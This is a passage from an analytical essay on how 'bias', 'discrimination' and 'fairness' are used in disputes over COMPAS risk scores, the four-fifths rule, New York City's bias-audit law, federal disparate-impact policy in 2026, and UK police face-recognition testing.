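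Flores and colleagues applied essentially Cleary's test to COMPAS when they checked whether the same relationship between score and arrest held for both races. But other test researchers had already criticised Cleary's test. In 1971 Robert Thorndike argued for judging how an institution uses a test, and said it should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. COMPAS fails a version of this standard at ProPublica's cutoff, because it flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were arrested again, but only 88 white defendants for every 100 who were.

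More definitions soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal false negative rates, which Google's glossary calls equality of opportunity. The same year Robert Linn described predictive parity, without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal false positive and false negative rates, as ProPublica later did. Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. He noted that one of the standards lay midway between two others, but doubted that his colleagues would accept it as a compromise.

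Researchers in the 1960s mostly wrote about bias and unfair discrimination, while those in the 1970s tried to define what made a test fair. The vocabulary of machine learning later changed in a similar way. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, notes that early researchers in the field called their work "discrimination-aware" and that "fair" came later. Hutchinson and Mitchell think the older wording had an advantage, because asking what makes a model unfair directs attention to causes that somebody might fix. The question is also more modest, since a researcher can show that a score has one particular fault without claiming to know everything that fairness requires.

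Work on formal definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after a journal devoted an issue to it in 1976. Cole and a colleague wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no agreed way to decide whether a test was fair. Linn had suggested part of the reason in 1976, when he wrote that each definition contained values that people needed to discuss openly.

### Headlines about bias

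Few newspaper readers in 2016 would have known that "bias" had a special meaning in testing research. ProPublica's subtitle didn't make clear which sense was meant, although the article gave the error rates. Within two days, a finding about two error rates had become an accusation of racism. SiliconANGLE published *Judges use biased, racist software to determine re-offending risk* (2016) the same day as ProPublica's article. The next day, Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published *ProPublica report* (2016) on her blog, mathbabe, with a headline saying that such models "are racist".

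The evidence was the same in each case, but "racist" usually suggests hostility or contempt, which a scoring formula doesn't have. Binns discusses philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's attitudes. On their view, a program cannot wrongly discriminate, though the people who design it or ignore its effects might. Binns adds that calling a system racist may still be justified as shorthand or for rhetorical effect. A drawback of the shorthand is that Northpointe could reply that its formula didn't use race, which is true but doesn't explain the false positives.

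Later coverage was sometimes more careful. In October 2016, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and two colleagues wrote in the Washington Post article *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* that it was "actually not that clear" whether the software was biased. But the unqualified claim of bias persisted. A summary by the campaign group Privacy International, *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, repeats the word in its title without specifying which kind of bias.

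### Whether the dispute was verbal

Chalmers's test, which is to restate a dispute without the disputed word, removes much of the apparent contradiction. Without the word "biased", ProPublica claims that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe claims that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either race. Both claims are roughly true, and anyone can check them from the same table.

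Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, argue that mixing up senses of "fairness" made the debate over COMPAS unproductive. They say people argued about whether the tool was fair without saying how they were judging it, so it was hard to tell which facts and goals they agreed on. They found a similar problem with "algorithm", which means a well-defined procedure to a computer scientist but often includes the people who use the procedure when scholars of communication say it. This difference matters in court. Mulligan and colleagues cite fieldwork by Angèle Christin, who found probation officers adjusting the information they entered until a risk tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved. One could consistently call the formula fair and that practice unfair. The paper proposes a list of questions to ask about any claim of fairness.

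With clearer terms in 2016, Flores and colleagues might have spent less time accusing the reporters of incompetence, and ProPublica could have explained why its critics' figures did not answer its complaint. But the history of testing suggests that definitions would not have ended the argument. Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and Linn wrote their standards as formulas, and Darlington compared several of them mathematically, yet the field still didn't agree on which to use.

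Mulligan and colleagues write that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how well COMPAS performed. A judge has reason to want a score that means the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not be arrested again has reason to want a low risk of being wrongly labeled high-risk, and no higher a risk than defendants of another race. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a court cannot give both of them everything they want, so it has to decide who will bear the errors, even if everyone has defined their terms.

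Suppose a court gives everyone who is flagged 30 days in jail and releases everyone else. In the example above, people who would not have been rearrested spend an average of 9 days in jail if they are in group A and 2.25 days if they are in group B. Chouldechova shows that under any rule of this kind, the difference equals the extra penalty for being flagged times the gap in false positive rates. Here that is 30 × (0.30 − 0.075), or 6.75 days. She calls such a difference disparate impact, but insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. If a flag brought drug treatment or help finding a job instead of jail, the same false positives would give group A more help, so Thorndike was right to ask how a test would be used before calling it fair.

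Neither equal false positive rates nor calibration guarantees fair treatment. A group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested another 500 people from group A who posed no risk and all got low scores, the group's rate would fall from 30% to 15%, but the 150 people wrongly flagged would be no better off. A score can be calibrated even if it ignores relevant information about individuals. A vendor could disregard everything known about the members of group A and tell the court that each has a 50% chance of a new arrest. That would be accurate on average, but if the court detained people at that level of risk, it would jail all 500 who posed none.

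*Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article by Mayson, lists at least seven kinds of equality one could demand of a score's results, including an equal ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS was far from meeting that standard. It made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, compared with 349 and 461 among white defendants.

Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias as a departure from a standard of symmetry, which fits both sides' use of the word. By that definition, COMPAS was clearly biased by ProPublica's standard and nearly unbiased by Northpointe's. In a county with Broward's base rates, any imperfect score would be biased by at least one of the two standards. Calling a risk score "biased" or "unbiased" is therefore not enough to criticise or defend it.

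Binns reaches a compatible conclusion from political philosophy. He thinks "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for various ideas about equality, and that people must choose between the measures before engineers can correct anything. Philosophers who believe in equality disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, such as welfare, resources or the ability to do certain things. A court that equalises false positive rates takes a position on a small part of that question, even if it doesn't intend to.

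One practical disagreement was largely about facts. Flores and colleagues feared that the accusation of bias would stall efforts to reduce the prison population and push courts back to unaided judgment, which earlier research had found less accurate than statistical scores. They thought scores might be less biased than the existing system. Neither their analysis nor ProPublica's can show whether this was true in Broward County, because neither measured how many harmless people judges there would have detained without COMPAS.

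## Discrimination: the four-fifths rule and New York's bias audits

To discriminate originally meant to tell things apart, and statisticians still use the word that way. In 1936 Ronald Fisher published the method now called discriminant analysis, which combines several measurements into one score to separate known classes. He used it to tell species of iris apart by the size of their petals and sepals. Banks want credit models with high "discriminatory power", which give worse scores to borrowers who later default than to those who repay. A common measure of this is how often the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one borrower of each kind. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS gets about 70% by this measure, where a coin toss would get 50%, so in the statistical sense COMPAS discriminates too little.

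Economists call it "statistical discrimination" when an employer can't easily find out how good an applicant is and so judges the applicant by the average for a group. The employer may bear the group no ill will, and the average may be correct. The Los Angeles water department's decision to charge women more for their pensions is another example. The name is confusing because it could also describe a statistical technique or discrimination detected with statistics. US law usually counts the practice as intentional discrimination, because the employer deliberately takes sex or race into account.

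Machine learning papers often use "discrimination" in another sense. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) found that researchers tend to present discrimination as an unjust correlation between a protected trait, such as race, and a measure such as the false positive rate, and then try to "remove" it. They object that American statutes define discrimination mainly by motive, intent and cause. Courts determine these from the circumstances of a case, and a programmer can't remove them from a model.

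### Treatment and impact in American law

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it stopped a power company from choosing workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas. The company applied both requirements to everyone, but they excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that the jobs called for either requirement.

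Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes how a disparate impact case proceeds. The plaintiffs first present evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need, though few win this way. Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, and 80% of male applicants pass but only 30% of female applicants do. The women could present these pass rates as evidence. The warehouse could respond that its boxes weigh 40 kilograms, and the women could then argue that workers could move the boxes with a trolley instead.

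The statistics require some judgment. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives the example of women who want to be firefighters in Brooklyn. A court could compare the share of women among Brooklyn's firefighters with the share of women in Brooklyn's population or in the whole city's. Plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population.

According to Xiang and Raji, machine learning researchers often take disparate treatment to mean using a protected trait as an input, and disparate impact to mean that outcomes differ between groups. But disparate treatment depends on intent, which a program doesn't have by itself, and a difference in outcomes is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Researchers also tend to write as if the law protected only minorities, but American law protects people of every race and both sexes, and white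 men have brought several of the landmark cases.

The simplified definitions also hide a conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Some computer scientists concluded that the law might forbid engineers from correcting a model after seeing its results by race. Xiang and Raji cite legal scholars who read the case more narrowly, because the Court gave weight to the time and money that firefighters had spent preparing for the exam. Developers of hiring software have mostly been cautious, and Raghavan and Kim report that concern about liability has limited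 the use of correction methods that take each applicant's race or sex as an input.

### How a screening rule became a definition

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on hiring tests that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. Watkins and Chen found no official explanation for the number, but they quote an account from a later handbook. In that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the staff who would enforce the guidelines couldn't carry one out. Some drafters favored a cutoff of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%.

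Federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces civil rights law in the workplace, adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The EEOC then had as many as 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, wanted a way to decide which to pursue. The agencies explained in 1979 that their rule of thumb "is not intended as a legal definition".

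A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. This just passes the rule, because the agencies treat only a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem.

Computer scientists turned the rule into a definition. In Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, a set of data has disparate impact if

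P(selected | minority) ÷ P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

where P(selected | minority) is the share of the minority group that gets the favorable outcome. Watkins and Chen reconstruct the changes that lead from the federal rule to this formula.

| Federal rule | Formula | What the change leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A low ratio is evidence for enforcement agencies | A low ratio is disparate impact | The employer's defense, the search for alternatives and the agencies' discretion |
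| Covers hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Covers any yes-or-no decision | The reason for assuming that "yes" is the good outcome |
| Considers each race, sex and ethnic group | Considers a minority and a majority | Differences between the groups that make up the minority |
| Compares with the most selected group | Compares with the majority | Cases in which a minority does best |

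The last change can reverse a result. If an employer selects 60% of a minority group and 40% of the majority, the formula gives 1.5, which passes. Under the federal rule, the majority's impact ratio is 0.67, which is low enough to investigate. The objection about merging groups is weaker, because Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing each minority with the majority separately.

Watkins and Chen change a term in their summary of the rule without noticing. They write that the agencies treat a low ratio as evidence of "disparate impact", but the phrase in the *Guidelines* is "adverse impact". Lawyers often use the two interchangeably, but "adverse impact" is the agencies' name for the gap that an employer has to justify, so it was less likely to be mistaken for a finding of illegal discrimination.

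Feldman and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers, noting that a business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", and that their definition ignores statistical significance. But their paper gives two versions of the definition, which disagree when the ratio is exactly 0.8. The employer who selects 50 men and 40 women has a disparate impact under the formula above, but not under the later version, which requires a ratio below 0.8.

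The formula let them prove a theorem that happens to connect the neutral sense of "discriminate" with the accusing one. Roughly, if application forms don't let a program discriminate between men and women, a program that selects applicants from those forms can't discriminate much against women. Suppose someone knows only which of the 200 applicants that employer selected, and has to guess each applicant's sex. Guessing "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone else is wrong for 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The average error is 45%, slightly better than a coin toss. If no program can guess sex from the forms with an average error of 45% or less, then no method of choosing from those forms can select at least 40% of the women and still have a ratio of 0.8 or lower, because its choices could be used to guess sex with an average error of 45% or less. In general the threshold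 is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority group selected.

The 80% threshold spread further through software toolkits, many of them free, that calculate fairness statistics for a model. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven of these toolkits on February 16, 2022, and found that six suggested the threshold.

| Toolkit | Name for the ratio in February 2022 | Suggested 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes |
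| IBM's AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Microsoft's Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No |
| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | Yes |
| Fairplay | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Only two of the seven called the ratio "disparate impact", although others used the phrase in their documentation. The documentation for Audit-AI called the four-fifths rule a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. Fairplay's product was for mortgage lenders, and the federal regulations on fair lending don't mention the rule. Aequitas also applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to several other statistics and called any result inside it fair. COMPAS would have passed by that standard on predictive parity, where the ratio between Black and white defendants was about 1.07, and failed on false positives,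 where it was 1.9.

Watkins and Chen worry about the scale of this, because people had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times. But over half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, the one toolkit without a threshold. Omitting the threshold doesn't always stop people from using one. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. They concede that it is hard to show how much the paper by Feldman and colleagues contributed, since a developer could also have taken the number straight from the federal rule.

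### A cheap screen and a poor target

The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead. The larger firm's result isn't conclusive either, since chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

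The result also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, while one who hires 90% and 73% passes with 0.81. The first employer does not clearly do more damage to equal opportunity. At high selection rates, an employer can pass despite a large relative difference in rejection rates. If a background check clears 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is about 0.98, which passes easily, but the check rejects the second group at twice the rate of the first, 4% compared with 2%. Legal scholars noticed this problem in the 1970s, soon after the rule appeared.

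Courts have therefore used the rule sparingly. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and judges usually prefer tests of statistical significance. A ratio below 0.8 is not always enough to establish even the first part of a discrimination case, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be found liable.

Raghavan and Kim see a different danger when developers of hiring software aim for the ratio while building a model. A court looks back at what a practice did to real applicants, but developers can keep adjusting a model until it passes. They often test it, remove the data that contributes most to the gap, rebuild the model and test again. This may reduce discrimination, or it may only make a lawsuit harder to win. The ratio doesn't measure whether the model works, so a program that scores applicants at random will pass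 given enough applicants. Developers can also choose the test data. Adding some well-qualified women to it raises the ratio for women without changing how the model scores anyone. A model that passes with applicants in New York may also fail with applicants in Atlanta.

Although they criticize the ratio, Raghavan and Kim also supply much of a good defense of it. An agency with few statisticians needs a quick way to choose among 80,000 cases, and anyone can calculate a ratio from a list of applicants. The calculation doesn't require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done, which an employer never finds out. Prejudiced records can't distort the result either. The model that perfectly copied a bank's prejudiced loan officers, for example, made no errors by the bank's own records, but its impact ratio for the religion they refused would be zero. Raghavan and Kim add that developers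 can often find several equally accurate models with very different gaps between groups, so pressure to reduce the gap may do little harm to accuracy.

These are strong reasons to use the ratio to decide where to look. They don't justify using it to certify compliance, because they all depend on somebody then asking the employer for an explanation. Watkins and Chen fear that firms will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding out why a gap exists.

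### What New York calls a bias audit

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median if it gives scores. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 for Black women and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the published ratio would help a plaintiff bring a disparate-impact case.

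An audit that compares how often men and women score above the median can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.11.

News outlets described the law differently. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, quotes 2023 reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" or "is free from racial and gender bias". The six researchers, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. The search took them hundreds of hours because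 the city kept no public list.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues (2024), as reported by Gerchick and colleagues, found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because in a report with about 30 ratios, one would expect roughly one to be low even if only 4% are low overall. A journalist could honestly quote either figure, but the first might suggest to readers that about half the tools discriminate, and the second that few do.

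Missing data makes both figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits this was true of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). If the employer who selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men also has 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 are women, the selection rate for women is between 40/120 and 60/120, so their impact ratio is between 0.67 and 1.

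By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the method puts all the missing applicants in whichever group is being examined and assumes the tool rejected them. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure the tool's fairness. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some of the same results, and readers usually couldn't tell how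 much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The arithmetic also varied, and 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which shouldn't happen because the most selected group is the standard of comparison.

Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

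### The name, the law and the enforcement

If the same law had called its bias audit a "selection rate report", no journalist would have written that it made companies prove their software wasn't racist, and it would have been strange for an auditor to announce that a tool had passed. The vendor would have had to say that it had published its selection rates, which is accurate but less effective as marketing. The word "audit" misleads as much as "bias" does, because people expect an auditor to reach an opinion.

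Other problems would have remained because they come from the law itself. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters only glance at the scores can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. If an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although over 98% of those companies reportedly use applicant-tracking software. Not all of that software is covered, so the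 number of violations is unknown.

The lack of a passing mark is easier to defend. Requiring a ratio of 0.8 would have turned the toolkits' mistake into law and given developers a reason to game the number. Publishing the ratios leaves the judgment to applicants, lawyers and regulators, which would be reasonable if they could find the audits and knew what the numbers meant.

The city also enforced the law badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. By DLA Piper's account, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 among the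 same companies. Staff had neither used their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether its intake process was working. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

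A clearer name than "bias audit" would not have redirected any phone calls. It might have led to a few more, though this is a guess, because applicants who read that a tool has had a bias audit have little reason to complain about it, and a department that waits for complaints will then hear nothing. The City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

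### Disparate impact in federal policy in 2026

New York borrowed the impact ratio from federal practice, but the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for effects alone and press them to take race into account. The office argued that the doctrine, properly understood, covers only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

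The office would also require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. It would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful, and any alternative would have to serve the business equally well. It would treat aptitude tests as job-related unless a plaintiff showed otherwise. Duke Power, which lost in 1971 because it could not justify its tests, would apparently have started with that presumption in its favor.

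Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In July the Education Department withdrew its rule on disparate impact. It will no longer consider a school policy discriminatory for disproportionately harming one group of students unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported a retreat by the Federal Trade Commission in August. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are presumably the *Uniform Guidelines* of 1978. If so,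 the four-fifths rule would no longer have an official source, though it would remain in the toolkits.

Disparate impact remains part of American law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act itself sets out the employer's defense and the role of alternatives, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading. Civil rights groups and private plaintiffs brought most of the cases that shaped the doctrine, and they can still sue. Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the Justice Department. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not they intend it. Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about such tools from October 2027. It won't require bias audits, but courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias as evidence. Colorado's lawmakers have used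 their own term, "algorithmic discrimination".

Barring the word "discrimination" would not settle the dispute over the federal change, although the change looks like a redefinition, since the same school policy could count as discrimination one week and not the next. Both sides can agree that a test excludes more Black applicants than white ones and that nobody intended it to, yet disagree about whether the employer must justify using it. Xiang and Raji describe two purposes that people have found in discrimination law: stopping decision-makers from classifying people by race or sex, and dismantling hierarchies between groups, even if that sometimes requires treating the groups differently. The Justice Department's appeal to a "colorblind Constitution" fits the first purpose. Someone who holds the second will think that Duke Power's tests were wrong whatever the company intended. Judges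 have disagreed about this for years, and some regard unequal outcomes mainly as evidence of a hidden motive.

New York's Local Law 144 requires bias audits to report results for the race and sex categories that employers use in their annual workforce reports to the EEOC. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to end those reports, so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

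## Bias and statistical significance: tests of police face recognition

New York's law sets no passing mark for a bias audit, but the laboratory that tests face recognition for British police counts a system as fair to different groups if it finds no statistically significant difference between the groups. Officials have then told the public that the software has no bias, which is a much stronger claim.

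Face recognition software scores how similar two pictures of faces are. The police set a match threshold, and the software reports a possible match whenever a score is above it. In a false match, the two pictures show different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police are looking for.

A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one at least that large, usually less than 5% of the time, when the groups' true rates are equal. In ordinary English, "significant" means large or important. Statistical significance also depends on how many people are tested, so a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a test of a million people, and a serious one may not be in a test of fifty.

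### What a clean result can show

Suppose a police force sends 300 people who are not on its watchlist past a camera, and the software raises no false alerts. If the true rate of false alerts is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. When a test produces no false alerts, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit. At a rate of 1%, a camera that scanned 30,000 people a day would raise about 300 false alerts a day.

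A test can also record no false alerts even when the false alert rate differs between groups. If the true rates were 0.05% for one group and 0.5% for another, a test with 300 people from each would record no false alerts about one time in five.

### American "demographic differentials"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run much larger tests. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) studied how error rates vary with age, sex, and race or country of birth. According to NIST, they tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people.

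infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reproduces the announcement, in which NIST wrote that most of the algorithms had "demographic differentials". The term describes a gap without blaming anyone for it. But NIST explained it to the public as a difference in how well an algorithm matches two images of the same person. Taken literally, this leaves out false matches, which involve two different people and are the errors that put innocent people under suspicion.

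Journalists and lobbyists soon replaced the neutral term with moral ones. The Washington Post reported that the study confirmed the racial bias of many systems. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited a think tank's analysis whose title began "The Critics Were Wrong" and called the best algorithms "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". Both claims can be true, because the first is about many algorithms and the second is about the best ones. Patrick Grother had warned, in a statement that HSToday printed, that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms". A police force needs to know how its own algorithm performs at the threshold it uses.

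### The Metropolitan Police's live cameras

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) provided that information for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers (acting extras and police cadets) walked repeatedly past live police cameras in London and Cardiff. The researchers later compared the footage with about 178,000 police photographs. This set was about 20 times the size of any watchlist the police had used, which made errors easier to find.

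The table shows how many volunteers the software falsely matched at least once.

| Match threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, with adjusted face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of walks past the cameras | 26% | 29% | 45% |

Mansfield reported a statistically significant imbalance at the two lowest thresholds but not at 0.60, the software's default. He therefore called the system "equitable" at 0.60 and above. Under his criteria, a system is equitable if the groups' results don't vary, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes virtually no difference in practice. The second criterion is strange because a system passes more easily when the laboratory tests fewer people.

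The result at 0.60 is weak evidence that the groups' true rates are equal. With adjusted face detection, the software falsely matched seven people, none of them white. If race made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. The software also recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time and everyone else on it 90% of the time. Chance would produce a gap that large 5.1% of the time, so the difference just missed being statistically significant.

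The police can still reasonably argue that the threshold is part of the system, and that it would be unfair to judge a force by errors at a setting it doesn't use. At a threshold of 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people who walked past. The estimates by group were about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and less than 1 in 10,000 for white people and Asian women. If 1,000 Black men passed the camera each day, the police could expect to wrongly flag one of them about every four days. At 0.62, Mansfield expected only one or two false alerts of any kind in a day's deployment. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts for every group, and an officer still decides whether to stop anyone.

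This argument depends on the third criterion, that the difference is too small to matter. It doesn't need statistical significance, but it does require the police to say how many wrongful stops are acceptable. Big Brother Watch's *Don't use facial recognition at Notting Hill carnival, rights groups tell police* describes one such stop. Shaun Thompson was on his way home from volunteering with an anti-violence group when a camera wrongly flagged him. Officers surrounded him and held him for half an hour. His legal challenge was under way in August 2025.

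The argument also holds only while the police keep to the threshold. The Minderoo Centre, a research group at Cambridge, pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had used a threshold of 0.55 in its trials from 2016 to 2019. That is lower than any setting in the table, although those trials used an earlier version of the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called Mansfield's test a snapshot of one system.

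### How each side described the results

In *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the police wrote that some settings had "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The grammar is odd, but the statement is fair because it mentions both the settings and the kind of test.

The police also wrote there that retrospective searches, which compare a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs, had "no demographic performance variation". This was true but misleading, because Mansfield had measured only whether the software ranked the right person first when that person was in the database, and it always did. He did not calculate a false match rate for these searches, but he listed the volunteers who received the highest scores for similarity to somebody else. Of the 17 whose scores reached 0.56, 11 were Black.

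In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, had defended using live cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival by saying, without the earlier qualifications, that the algorithm "does not perform in a way which exhibits bias". This was false as a description of the algorithm. Mansfield had told Members of Parliament that at low thresholds it "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined", though he believed the police did not use such thresholds. If Rowley meant only the setting his officers used, his claim was unproven.

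The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) made the opposite mistake when it said Mansfield's study "confirms" that live face recognition has "significant race and sex biases", though it acknowledged that the police could use settings to mitigate them. The claim about race was true at the low thresholds, but the claim about sex was not, because the hit rates of 87% for women and 90% for men did not differ significantly, and at the lowest threshold the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men.

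### The national database

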